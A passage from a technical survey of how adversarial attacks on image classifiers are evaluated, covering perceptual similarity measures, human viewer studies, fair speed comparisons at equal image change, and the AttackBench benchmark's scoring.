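Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares the values that a neural network computes from the two images. The experimenter runs both images through a network such as AlexNet, an early image classifier, and collects the outputs of its internal layers. At each position in a layer, these outputs form a vector with one entry per channel. LPIPS scales each vector to length one, so that only its direction matters, and then divides by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate. If φ(x) is the list of all the resulting numbers, the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use is

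d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

A distance of zero means the network's features are identical for both images. The original version of LPIPS sums squared differences and weights the channels to fit human judgements of similarity, so its values are not comparable with those from this formula. A paper that reports LPIPS should name the version and the network.

LPIPS reflects changes in edges, textures and shapes that a pixel-by-pixel comparison can't detect. Its weakness is that the network it uses to compare images can itself be fooled. A perturbation that people can barely see may greatly change the network's features, especially if the attack targets the same network. An attack that uses LPIPS as its limit may also find visible changes that barely affect those features.

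The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It runs each set through the network Inception v3, computes the mean and covariance of the resulting features, and combines them as

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(S + S′ − 2(SS′)^½)

where m and m′ are the mean feature vectors of the original and attacked sets, S and S′ are their covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A low FID means that the attacked images, as a group, have similar features to the originals. It doesn't mean that each image resembles its own original. If an "attack" merely exchanged the robin photograph for the wren photograph and vice versa, the FID would be zero.

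A single image has no FID, so the score can't go into the record for each image. It also depends on the number of images, because small sets give values that are too high. Attacks on Inception v3 may also raise the FID by disturbing the features it compares.

### The same L2 size with different visibility

Suppose random noise moves every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 3/255. An attacker could instead brighten only one square of 16 by 16 pixels. The square contains 1/196 of the pixels, so each value in it can move √196 = 14 times as far, or 42/255, for the same L2 norm. Both images have a PSNR of 38.6 dB. The noise would be hard to see in most photographs, while the square would stand out against a clear sky.

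SSIM can even be higher for the square than for the noise. In a perfectly flat area, the noise lowers SSIM to about 0.87. The square affects only the 1.3% of windows that overlap it, so the average would stay near 0.99 even if SSIM fell to zero in all of them. The L∞ norm differs between the two images, but it would be just as large if the attack had changed only one pixel value by 42/255.

Norms can also make different objects appear closer than two versions of the same object. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows a handwritten 7 and a 9 from MNIST with an L2 distance of 3.21. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.25, the budget in the FGSM experiment on MNIST, gives an L2 distance of 7, but people can still read the digit.

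### Tests with human viewers

Sharif and colleagues ran three online experiments in which a total of 399 participants each named the digit or object in 25 small images. In each, one group saw the original images. A second group saw attacked images that the researchers had tried to keep recognisable, and a third saw images with a perturbation of about the same size, designed to mislead people as well as the network. In the L0 experiment, a researcher edited the third group's digits by hand. In the other two, the researchers steered the attack towards a high SSIM for the second group and a low SSIM for the third. The table shows how often participants gave the correct label.

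| Norm and size of change | Data | Originals | Kept recognisable | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, distance of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L2 experiment gives the cleanest comparison because every attacked image was at an L2 distance of exactly 6 from its original. Both groups therefore had a PSNR of 19.3 dB, yet participants' accuracy differed by 32 percentage points. However, the perturbations were large. An L∞ of 0.1 is more than three times the common limit of 8/255, and an L2 of 6 on such a small image corresponds to a typical change of 28/255 per value. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that fooling people may be impossible at lower limits. Their task also measured whether participants could recognise the object, which they may do even when they see the noise clearly.

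Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, asked people how visible the changes were. They applied six attacks at five strengths to 12 ImageNet photographs, which gave 360 attacked images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people saw each attacked image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible"). The researchers then compared the average ratings with the scores from 18 measures. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation, where 1 means that a measure ranked the images exactly as the viewers did.

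| Measure | Rank correlation with viewers |
|---|---|
| MAD (Most Apparent Distortion) | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.645 |

These figures only partly support the abstract's claim that norms do not correlate with human judgement. L∞ correlated weakly, but L2 correlated more strongly than SSIM. L2 also matched PSNR exactly, as it must when all the images have the same size.

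The high correlations are partly due to the study's design. The attack strengths ranged from invisible to very annoying, and almost any measure can separate a barely altered photograph from a badly damaged one. Images at their first flip are usually near the invisible end, where ranking is harder and the correlations may be lower. All six attacks also added a gradient-based perturbation to the pixels, so the viewers compared similar kinds of damage.

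Laidlaw and colleagues tested seven attacks, including some that bend the image or change its colours, at three strengths each. Participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, saw the original and the attacked image in random order for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. They also showed identical pairs as a check, and participants called only 4.1% of these different.

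LPIPS with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. L2 did worse, and even LPIPS with an untrained network beat it. L2 probably did so well in the laboratory study because it works for comparing amounts of similar noise, though not for comparing noise with bending or recolouring. The 0.94 correlation is between averages for each attack and strength, so LPIPS may be less reliable for a single image.

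Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test in *Latent Transfer Attack*. Their attack, LTA, alters an image's compressed code, which part of the image generator Stable Diffusion then turns back into a picture. They showed eight participants 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks, one at a time, and asked whether each was original or modified. The table compares the answers with the image-quality scores of attacks built on ResNet-50. Higher is better for PSNR and SSIM, and lower is better for LPIPS and FID.

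| Attack | Judged original | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack (diffusion model) | 57.0% | 23.31 | 0.757 | 0.124 | 49.0 |
| GI-FGSM (pixel noise) | 19.2% | 25.86 | 0.718 | 0.323 | 95.8 |
| LTA | 19.0% | 22.26 | 0.742 | 0.235 | 96.9 |
| P2FA (pixel noise) | 11.5% | 26.92 | 0.765 | 0.232 | 121.1 |

Participants judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original. P2FA's images had the best PSNR and SSIM, but participants judged them original least often. They judged DiffAttack's images original most often, even though these had a lower PSNR than those from either pixel-noise attack. DiffAttack also had the best LPIPS and FID. Ranking the attacks by FID gives the same order as ranking them by the participants' judgments, although with only four attacks this could easily be luck.

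If all eight participants saw every image, each percentage comes from 400 answers. The uncertainty would be three to five percentage points if the answers were independent, but it is larger because answers from the same person tend to be similar. DiffAttack's lead is probably too large to be due to chance. The 0.2-point gap between GI-FGSM and LTA is too small to be meaningful, and P2FA's last place might change with eight different participants. The participants never saw the original beside the attacked image, so the study tested whether a picture looked natural, and a visibly altered picture can still look natural. Shaar and colleagues treat the result only as an indication of direction.

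### Frequency scores and quality profiles

A perturbation made of broad, smooth variations (low frequencies) can have the same L2 norm as one made of fine grain (high frequencies). In a 2020 experiment, *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* compared perturbations in separate frequency bands. Low-frequency perturbations mainly caused colour artefacts, while middle and high frequencies produced textures that were harder to notice. The paper concludes that people are more sensitive to low-frequency changes.

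Masatomo Yoshida and Masahiro Okuda published the IFAP attack in *IEEE Access* in December 2025. IFAP computes a perturbation from the model's gradients, splits it into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, and reshapes it to follow the image's own spectrum. Smooth images should therefore receive mostly smooth changes, while rough images should receive grainier ones. According to Doshisha University's *Stress-Testing AI Vision Systems* (2026), IFAP's images stayed closer to the originals in structure and texture than those from existing methods, and its perturbations survived JPEG compression and blurring better.

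Yoshida and Okuda also introduced a score, Frequency Cosine Similarity (Freq_Cossim), which measures how closely the shape of the perturbation's spectrum matches that of the original image. The cosine similarity of two spectra a and b, with one entry for each frequency k, is generally

cos(a, b) = Σₖ aₖbₖ / (‖a‖₂ · ‖b‖₂)

This score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same shape, because spectra of strengths are never negative. Making a perturbation ten times as strong doesn't change the score, so any score of this type needs a norm or PSNR beside it. A high score may not mean low visibility either, because photographs usually have most of their energy in the low frequencies, where people notice changes more easily. IFAP also has an advantage on Freq_Cossim, since it shapes its perturbations to match the spectrum that the score uses. Ratings from human viewers would be a more independent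 test.

*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) splits the clean and attacked images into frequency bands and uses cosine similarity to compare the two within each band. This shows which bands the attack changed, whereas Freq_Cossim shows whether the perturbation's spectrum resembles the image's.

Because each score misses something, it can be more useful to group attacks by all their scores together. In the ResNet-50 results of Shaar and colleagues, six attacks that don't use a generative model have PSNRs of 25 to 27 dB and LPIPS values of 0.23 to 0.32. DiffAttack has a lower PSNR than these six but a much better LPIPS. LTA has the lowest PSNR of all and an LPIPS near the better end of the six. A difference in PSNR between two of the six probably reflects the amount of noise, but it is little help in judging whether an image from DiffAttack looks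 better than one from a pixel-noise attack. Eight attacks are too few to draw firm boundaries between groups.

### What to report

A report on fooling speed should state the norm the attack constrains, at least one perceptual measure, and when both were measured.

The norm should be measured on the saved image, because the perturbation's actual size can differ from the nominal budget. LTA has a nominal L∞ budget of 16/255 but enforces it only through a penalty in its loss. Its average PSNR of 22.26 dB is below 24.0 dB, the lowest possible within that budget, so at least some of its images must exceed the budget. Raising the nominal budget from 4/255 to 32/255 also left the average success rate almost unchanged, at about 89.5% to 89.9%.

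LPIPS is the safest default perceptual measure when the attacks make different kinds of changes, as long as its network is neither the target nor part of the attack. SSIM takes little compute and is an alternative for attacks that only add noise. FID can supplement either one for a whole test set.

It matters when image quality is measured, because an attack can keep changing the image after the label flips. In the robin example, PSNR falls from 36.1 dB at the first flip, after four steps, to 30.1 dB at the end of the run, after eight. Shaar and colleagues found a similar trade-off in LTA, where transfer success rose but LPIPS and FID worsened between 50 and 200 optimisation steps.

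The first-flip step count should therefore be reported with the image quality at that step. DDN keeps shrinking the perturbation after the first flip, so pairing this count with the quality of the final image would describe a combination of speed and quality that the attack never achieved.

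## Comparing speed at equal image change

An attack may flip the label in fewer steps only because its steps are larger. To compare speed fairly, the experimenter must therefore hold the change to the image equal across attacks and choose how to measure that change. The choice of measure can reverse which attack is faster, even for a classifier small enough to work out by hand.

### A four-pixel example

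Suppose an image has four pixels, and the margin is a weighted sum of their values plus a constant. The weights are 9, 1, 1 and 1, the margin starts at 2.9, and the pixels can take any value, so there is no clipping.

A sign attack reduces every pixel by 0.05 at each step. This lowers the margin by 0.05 × (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. After four steps the margin is 0.5, and the fifth step lowers it to −0.1, which flips the label.

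A gradient attack changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, so the first pixel moves nine times as far as each of the others. The gradient gives the direction of the step but not its length. The experimenter can match the length of the sign step, but the result depends on the norm used, because the sign step measures 0.05 in L∞, 0.1 in L2 and 0.2 in L1.

| Size copied from the sign step | Change to the first pixel | Change to each other pixel | Fall in margin per step | Steps to flip |
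|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ = 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.467 | 7 |
| L2 = 0.1 | 0.098 | 0.011 | 0.917 | 4 |
| L1 = 0.2 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 1.400 | 3 |

In the L1 row, the weights add up to 12, so the step is 0.2/12 times the weights. It lowers the margin by (0.2/12) × (81 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 1.4. Two such steps leave a margin of 0.1, and the third flips the label. The other rows use the same calculation but replace 12 with the length of the weight vector (√84, about 9.17) for L2 and the largest weight (9) for L∞.

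The sign attack takes five steps, which makes it faster than the gradient attack under L∞ but slower under L2 and L1. L∞ measures only the largest change, so once one pixel has changed by 0.05, the other three can change by the same amount without increasing the L∞ norm. L1 counts every change equally, although changing a pixel with a weight of 1 has only a ninth of the effect of changing the first pixel by the same amount. Under L1, changing only the first pixel, by the full 0.2 per step, would be faster still, because it lowers the margin by 1.8 per step and flips the label in two steps.

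The same order holds for any linear classifier. With n pixels and weights w, a gradient step lowers the margin R times as much as a sign step of the same L2 length, and R² times as much as one of the same L1 size, where

R = √n · ‖w‖₂ / ‖w‖₁

R is at least 1, and equals 1 only if all the weights have the same magnitude. In the example, R is 1.53 and R² is 2.33. Under L∞, the sign step lowers the margin at least as much as any other step of the same size.

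### Four losses with steps of equal size

In 2020, Ozbulak and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first comparison of gradient-based attacks that held the amount of perturbation constant. They attacked a ResNet-50 with four losses, making 1,000 targeted adversarial images from ImageNet photographs for each loss in each of two settings. The first loss was cross-entropy. The second used only the sign of the cross-entropy gradient, as I-FGSM does. The third raised the logit of the target class. The fourth was the "multi-target" logit loss that C&W is based on, which also took into account the target's closest competing class.

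In the first setting, they multiplied every gradient by 0.0005, whatever its size. In the second, they rescaled each step so that its absolute pixel changes added up to 5:

step = 5 · P / Σ|P|

where P is the gradient or its sign. They let every attack run for 250 iterations and recorded when the prediction first changed. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Loss | Iterations with equal multiplier | Iterations with equal perturbation per step |
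|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 ± 71 | 55 ± 28 |
| Sign of cross-entropy | 80 ± 37 | 116 ± 52 |
| Logit | 134 ± 72 | 80 ± 47 |
| Multi-target logit | 126 ± 73 | 95 ± 52 |

At equal image change, the sign attack fell from first place to last. Taking the sign greatly enlarges the step, so with an equal multiplier the sign attack changed the image far more at each iteration. Ozbulak and colleagues concluded that using an equal multiplier is unsuitable for judging speed. The standard deviations are wide because the images differ, but with 1,000 images per loss, each mean is uncertain by only about two iterations, so the reversal is not due to chance.

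The second setting is also biased, because it equalises the L1 size of the steps, which puts sign steps at a disadvantage, as the four-pixel example shows. The sign attack needed 2.1 times as many iterations as the cross-entropy gradient. If the network behaved like a linear classifier, steps of equal L2 length would reduce that factor to √2.1, or about 1.45, and steps of equal L∞ size would put the sign attack ahead. A deep network is not linear, so only a new run could confirm these figures. Even so, the conclusion that I-FGSM is the slowest attack at equal perturbation should be limited to perturbation measured in L1. The order of the three losses that don't use the sign is probably more reliable, because their steps are more alike.

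The two columns are hard to compare. A total change of 5, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, is 0.000033 per pixel value, 15 times less than the 0.0005 of the first setting. A sign attack with such small steps should need many more iterations, but the mean rose only from 80 to 116. Perhaps the two settings used different pixel scales. Comparisons within a column don't depend on the explanation.

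The published times, 4.05 to 4.30 seconds in the first setting and 5.6 to 5.8 seconds in the second, cover all 250 iterations, not just those needed to reach the flip. Ozbulak and colleagues describe the multi-target logit loss as only 3% slower than the fastest method, which is true of the time per iteration. But in the second setting, reaching the flip would take about 1.2 seconds with cross-entropy (55 iterations) and about 2.2 seconds with the multi-target logit loss (95 iterations), or 80% longer.

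Step counts from different papers are even less comparable. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reports that PGD fools an undefended ResNet-50 in a median of three iterations. Its steps were 1/255, about eight times as large as the sign steps in the first column above. It also counted any misclassification as a success, while Ozbulak and colleagues aimed for a chosen class.

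### Matching the final image

Attacks with the same step size can change an image by different amounts. With equal perturbation per step, the multi-target logit loss took 15 more iterations than the plain logit loss, but its total perturbation was smaller when the classifier's prediction flipped. This can happen because later steps partly undo earlier ones, which leaves the final image closer to the original than if every step had added to the change.

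An equal-step comparison is best for studying the update rule. Comparing attacks at equal final quality is better for finding which one reaches an acceptable image sooner. The experimenter sets a limit q on the distance between the original and attacked images, such as an LPIPS of 0.05, and lets each attack use the step size that suits it best. The success curve then counts an image as a success only if it fools the classifier and stays within q.

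When two attacks are compared at the same q, every image counted as a success meets the same standard of quality. Matching the attacks' average quality is a weaker control, because an average can combine many nearly perfect images with a few ruined ones. Like the mean step count over successes, it can also favor an attack that fails on hard images, because the easy images left in the average need little change. The experimenter should choose the step size on a separate set of images, since any passes used to try several sizes on a test image count toward that image's total.

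In *IOI*, Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2024) did the reverse, equalising the speed and strength of the attacks and then comparing the images. They attacked no-reference quality metrics rather than classifiers. These metrics are networks that rate how good an image looks without access to an original. A developer could attack such a metric to raise a video program's place in a benchmark. Because there is no label to flip, they measured success by relative gain, the rise in the metric's score divided by the range of possible scores.

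The IOI paper introduces an attack of the same name and compares it with rivals, running each attack for a single iteration. IOI takes one FGSM step, removes its effect on the strongest frequency components of the image, and weakens the remaining change in smooth areas, where people would notice it. The researchers ran IOI at a fixed strength and recorded its gain on each image, then raised each rival's strength in small increments until it reached the same gain on that image. The table shows the results for five attacks on the PaQ-2-PiQ metric, averaged over 1,000 images.

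| Attack | Relative gain | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | Time for one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.40% | 0.884 | 33.6 | 0.134 | 0.025 s |
| NVW | 7.17% | 0.897 | 34.7 | 0.120 | 0.059 s |
| Korhonen and You | 7.36% | 0.872 | 33.1 | 0.151 | 0.037 s |
| AdvJND | 6.61% | 0.740 | 29.5 | 0.208 | 10.38 s |
| IOI | 7.33% | 0.950 | 33.4 | 0.059 | 0.028 s |

NVW, AdvJND and the attack by Korhonen and You also try to hide the noise where people are less likely to see it. IOI had clearly the best SSIM and LPIPS, but NVW had the best PSNR. So the choice of quality measure can change which attack wins, as the choice of norm did in the four-pixel example. In a separate experiment on 12 videos, 685 participants chose the better-looking of two attacked versions. IOI got the highest preference score, 2.97, and NVW came second with 2.16.

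AdvJND matches IOI's speed only nominally, since its single iteration took about 370 times as long because it first computes a map of visible differences. The match in strength failed on another metric, Hyper-IQA, where IOI reached a gain of 7.86%, AdvJND 4.09% and FGSM only 1.03%. The search stops when more strength no longer raises the gain, and as printed it keeps the last image it tried, which may be more damaged than the best one. IOI's lead over FGSM holds despite this, since FGSM achieved a smaller gain even with a badly degraded image. AdvJND's higher PSNR on Hyper-IQA (37.1 dB, compared with 33.5 for IOI) is less meaningful, because its attack was also weaker.

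The ranking also held only at the chosen speed. When Shumitskaya and colleagues allowed 20 iterations and matched the attacks at a gain of 13%, the attack by Korhonen and You scored slightly better than IOI on SSIM and LPIPS and 2.7 dB higher on PSNR. They describe IOI's main strength as its effectiveness in a single iteration.

The method also works for classifiers if the margin replaces the quality score. The experimenter strengthens each attack until the margin reaches a set negative value, then compares the images. An attack that never reaches that value should count as a failure, and its damaged image should be left out of the average.

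### Tracing a frontier

Comparing attacks at one level of quality or speed gives one point per attack, while a frontier shows the whole range of trade-offs between the two. To find it, the experimenter runs each attack with many step sizes, from very small to very large, and plots the median number of passes against the median image distance at the first flip. At the same success rate, one setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. The settings that no other setting dominates form the frontier.

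For a linear classifier, the frontier is a single point. In the four-pixel example, a sign attack with freely chosen steps can flip the label with one step of just over 0.242 per pixel. A hundred steps, each a hundredth of that size, would produce the same image. In practice, the frontier slopes because an attack with large steps usually overshoots the class boundary by part of a step, and because a deep network's gradient changes along the way, so an attack that computes it more often can find a shorter route.

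Machiraju, Herzog and Frossard (2023), in *Frequency-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Deep Learning Models against Image Corruptions*, plotted speed and quality for one attack, MUFIA. MUFIA splits an image's brightness into frequencies and multiplies each by a factor that it adjusts at each iteration, which can blur, darken or brighten the image. Against a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, one iteration reduced accuracy by 10%, and ten fooled the network completely. The average LPIPS stayed well below 0.45.

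That threshold is generous because it is the largest distance found in a standard set of corrupted images, including fog and motion blur, where the average is only about 0.13. The curves also cover only MUFIA, so they show that ten iterations are enough but not whether ten is fast compared with other attacks. Each point on the curves averages over all the images at that iteration, including those that MUFIA kept changing after the classifier's label had flipped.

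Machiraju and colleagues also varied λ, the weight that MUFIA's loss gives to similarity with the original. With ten iterations, a higher λ improved LPIPS but left more images correctly classified, and with λ above 5 the attack could no longer change images enough to fool the network. Their main experiments used λ = 20 with 100 iterations and larger image blocks, and still reduced the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 to zero. A trade-off measured at one iteration count may therefore not hold at another.

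*Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) varies the share of the image that an attack may alter, from all of it down to the central quarter. It reports changes in PSNR, SSIM and the number of iterations needed for misclassification, up to a limit of 250. These are the right measurements for a frontier, but PSNR favours small regions. If each altered pixel changes by as much as before, limiting the attack to a quarter of the image raises PSNR by 6 dB, even if the change there is just as visible. The FGSM results also don't belong on the same frontier as those for PGD and C&W, because FGSM only had to halve the network's confidence, while the other two had to make it predict a wrong label.

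*PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports both better image quality and fewer iterations. On 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, its attack fooled ResNet-50 every time, with an average of 34.2 iterations, a PSNR of 52.93 dB and a total running time of 57 seconds. Three rival attacks reached 41.9 to 46.4 dB and took between 193 and 4,085 seconds on the same machine.

The times are a fair comparison of the programs as released, but the iteration counts are not. The other attacks' counts of 150, 200 and 1,000 are their default run lengths, while 34.2 is the average step at which PGD-Imp stopped. Another attack might have changed the classifier's label for many images early and then used its remaining iterations for something else.

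PGD-Imp adds two strategies to ordinary PGD. The first divides the budget ε into T steps of increasing size. With ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale and T = 100, the steps grow from about 0.002 to 0.16 levels. The second strategy rounds the image after each step and stops as soon as the rounded image fools the classifier. It checks this only after at least one pixel value has changed by a whole level.

That condition largely determines the count. Rounding removes any change of less than half a level, and the steps don't add up to half a level until step 25 with these settings, or step 50 with ε = 2. The reported averages, 34.2 and 56.3, are only slightly above these minimums, so they mainly reflect the schedule. Li and colleagues likewise found that the count grows in proportion to T and falls as ε rises. Their average of 67.6 iterations for MobileNet-V2 doesn't fit, because the attack on that network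 had the shortest running time of all and again changed no pixel value by more than one level.

The effect of each strategy is easier to see in their experiments that leave out parts of the method. Together, the results form a small frontier between number of steps and image change for ResNet-50. Every variant succeeded on at least 99.9% of the images.

| Variant | ε | Iterations | PSNR (dB) | Dominated by another variant |
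|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, short run | 2 | 10 | 43.72 | Yes |
| PGD, long run | 2 | 100 | 44.03 | Yes |
| PGD with increasing steps | 2 | 100 | 46.99 | Yes |
| PGD with early stopping | 2 | 9.9 | 47.77 | No |
| Small equal steps, early stopping | 8 | 31.9 | 52.30 | No |
| Increasing steps, early stopping | 8 | 34.2 | 52.93 | No |
| Increasing steps, early stopping | 2 | 56.3 | 53.29 | No |

Early stopping improves both speed and quality because it ends the run near the first flip, before PGD uses up its budget. At ε = 2, adding increasing steps to early stopping improves quality by another 5.5 dB but takes almost six times as many iterations. The increase in step length seems to matter less than the small size of the steps, since at ε = 8, small steps of equal length came within 0.63 dB and took two fewer iterations. PGD-Imp is faster than a full-length PGD run and gives better quality,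 but it is slower than PGD with early stopping alone.

The final images are very close to the originals. A PSNR of 52.93 dB corresponds to a mean squared error of about 0.33. If no pixel value moves by more than one level, about a third of the values change.

*AdvAD* (2025) shows a similar pattern in an attack modelled on diffusion. The basic attack used 1,000 iterations to steer the image towards an error. One strategy cut that number to 3.97, and adding a second raised it slightly but made the perturbation smaller still.

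### Why one combined score hides the trade-off

Many attacks minimise a sum of two terms, one for misclassification and one for damage to the image. Such a sum works as an objective for the attack but is a poor way to report a result.

Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, use such a sum to mix existing attacks. At each stage, DASH runs ten attacks on the image, including FGSM, PGD and C&W, and takes a weighted average of their outputs. The average becomes the input to the next stage. DASH learns the weights in advance by minimising

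L = 1.3 · p(y) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM)

where p(y) is the probability of the correct class. The sum sets a price for image quality: DASH gains as much from lowering p(y) by 0.10 as it loses when SSIM falls by 0.13. An image with a p(y) of 0.30 and an SSIM of 0.97 scores 0.42. So does an image with a p(y) of 0.02 and an SSIM of about 0.61. The first is nearly intact, but with 100 classes it may still have the correct label, while the second almost certainly fools the classifier and is probably badly damaged. Neither the score nor the weights tell a reader which of the two the attack produced.

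The scale of each term in the loss also matters. In its supplement, *DASH* replaces SSIM with LPIPS in the loss, and the resulting images have a worse LPIPS than before, 0.0155 instead of 0.0139. One possible reason is that LPIPS values this small add almost nothing to the sum, so minimizing the loss does little to reduce them.

Nafi and colleagues report success, image quality and time separately, and their results show that they did not compare the attacks at equal image quality. The table shows part of their results on a CIFAR-100 network trained to resist attacks. The average success rate covers tests with no further defence and with four defences that clean or compress the image first.

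| Attack | Seconds per image | Success without further defence | Average success | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.11 | 100% | 84.1% | 0.944 | 0.0153 | 32.5 |
| AdvAD | 0.51 | 82.2% | 79.1% | 0.832 | 0.0288 | 45.7 |
| DASH | 0.96 | 100% | 99.8% | 0.944 | 0.0139 | 41.1 |
| DiffAttack | 12.44 | 77.5% | 77.2% | 0.912 | 0.0169 | 42.3 |

DASH took about nine times as long as C&W and a thirteenth as long as DiffAttack. The times are for generating one image and appear to leave out the 100 rounds in which DASH learns its weights. DASH is better than DiffAttack in every column and AdvAD in every column except time. Its advantage over C&W is narrower and comes from how often its images still fool the network after cleaning or compression. Without these defences, both attacks always succeeded, with the same SSIM to three decimal places, and C&W had the better FID.

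Part of that lead may be due to the settings. Nafi and colleagues ran C&W for 100 steps with κ = 0, so its loss doesn't reward any further margin once the wrong class is ahead, and a little compression can reverse the misclassification. DASH keeps lowering the probability of the correct class. They tried several configurations of each rival attack and reported the best, but they didn't match computing time. A C&W attack with a larger κ and nine times as many steps would be a useful control.

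Two stages were enough to fool the same network every time when it had no further defence. Going from two stages to five took more computation but made the attack more resistant to defences, raising the average success rate from 99.5% to almost 100%. It also made the images worse, with SSIM falling from 0.946 to 0.929 and LPIPS rising from 0.0115 to 0.0209.

A score that combines speed and quality has the same weakness. Suppose the score is PSNR minus a penalty for each iteration. At ε = 2, PGD-Imp gives 47.77 dB after 9.9 iterations with early stopping alone, and 53.29 dB after 56.3 iterations with both strategies. The slower variant scores higher only if the penalty is below about 0.12 dB per iteration. The measurements don't determine the right penalty. Someone generating images for adversarial training might accept a high one, but someone making a few images for a test with viewers might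 ignore speed altogether.

Some useful attacks can never rank first under a weighted sum of steps and image change. Suppose attack A needs 5 steps and produces an LPIPS of 0.30, B needs 10 steps for 0.22, and C needs 20 steps for 0.02. If the score is LPIPS plus a penalty per step, B beats A only if the penalty is below 0.016, and it beats C only if the penalty is above 0.02. No penalty meets both conditions, so B never ranks first. Yet B is the best choice when the step limit is at least 10 but below 20. Plotting the three attacks by steps and LPIPS shows this without the need to choose a penalty.

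## Comparing image change at equal computing cost

An experimenter can also reverse the design by giving every attack the same amount of computation and comparing how much each one changes the image. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to do this for gradient-based attacks. It measures the change with the norm that each attack tries to keep small.

### How AttackBench counts and stops

AttackBench puts a wrapper around the classifier. The attack calls the wrapper as if it were the network, and the wrapper counts the forward and backward passes for each image. The limit is 2,000 passes, forward and backward combined, so an attack that makes one forward and one backward pass per iteration can run for 1,000 iterations.

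The wrapper has to stop an attack without changing the attack's code, since any edit could introduce errors. Once the attack has used its 2,000 passes on an image, the wrapper returns the correct label for every input and sets every gradient to zero. The attack's program may keep running, but it can't improve the image. The wrapper also stores the misclassified image with the smallest perturbation found so far. Many attack programs instead return the image from their last iteration, even if an earlier one was better.

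Fixed-budget attacks aren't designed to keep the image change far below ε, so AttackBench runs them with a series of budgets. Under L∞, it starts at 1/255, doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has one budget that fails and one that works, it narrows the gap by binary search. It normally divides the 2,000 passes among ten such trials. The 990 backward passes listed for PGD therefore correspond to ten runs of 99 iterations each.

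### From distances to a score

The result for each image is a distance d, the size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the classifier. It is zero if the classifier was wrong from the start and infinite if the attack failed. The robust accuracy at a budget ε is

ρ(ε) = (number of images with d > ε) / (number of all images)

The plot of ρ against ε is the security evaluation curve, which Cinà and colleagues call the robustness evaluation curve in the conference version of their paper. It starts at the accuracy on clean images and falls as the budget grows. A strong attack makes it fall early, which leaves a small area under the curve:

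AUSEC(ε₀) = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε₀

Each image adds to the height of the curve until ε reaches its distance d, so this area equals the average of min(d, ε₀) over all images.

The area alone doesn't show how much better an attack could have done. AttackBench therefore builds a reference by taking, for each image, the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found. It sets ε₀ to the largest of these reference distances, the point at which the reference curve reaches zero. The local optimality of an attack on one network is then

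LO = [ρ(0) · ε₀ − AUSEC(ε₀)] / [ρ(0) · ε₀ − AUSEC*(ε₀)]

where AUSEC* is the area for the reference and ρ(0) is the accuracy on clean images. (The published formula has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ(0), but the explanation beside it describes the clean accuracy.) The product ρ(0) · ε₀ is the area for an attack that never succeeds within ε₀. Such an attack scores 0, and an attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1. Global optimality is the average of the local scores over all networks, usually given as a percentage.

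Suppose a test has five images, and the classifier mislabels one of them without any attack. Two attacks reach the following L2 distances on the other four:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | failed | 2.0 |

Here ε₀ is 2.0 and the clean accuracy is 0.8, so an attack that never works has an area of 1.6. The areas are 4.3/5 = 0.86 for A, 4.4/5 = 0.88 for B (whose failure counts as 2.0) and 4.0/5 = 0.80 for the reference. A's local optimality is (1.6 − 0.86)/(1.6 − 0.80) = 0.925, and B's is 0.90.

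A failure counts the same as a success at ε₀, so failing on image 4 does not worsen B's score. The score should therefore always appear beside the success rate.

The score also depends on the hardest image, which sets ε₀. Suppose the reference distance is 0.5 on nearly every image and an attack always needs 1.0, twice as much. If ε₀ is 2, the attack scores about (2 − 1)/(2 − 0.5) = 0.67. If one harder image raises ε₀ to 10, the same attack scores about 0.95, so an attack can score 95% even when its perturbations are nearly always twice as large as the reference distance.

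### The attacks and networks

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and the original authors' code. They ran all the attacks untargeted and with default settings, except that they shortened the schedule for most versions of C&W to fit the limit. The test used the full CIFAR-10 test set and 5,000 ImageNet images.

Of the five CIFAR-10 networks, one was undefended, two were trained on attacked images, one had a certified defence (which can prove that small perturbations won't change a label) and one had a defence that makes gradients unreliable. The four ImageNet networks were an undefended ResNet-50 and three trained on attacked images.

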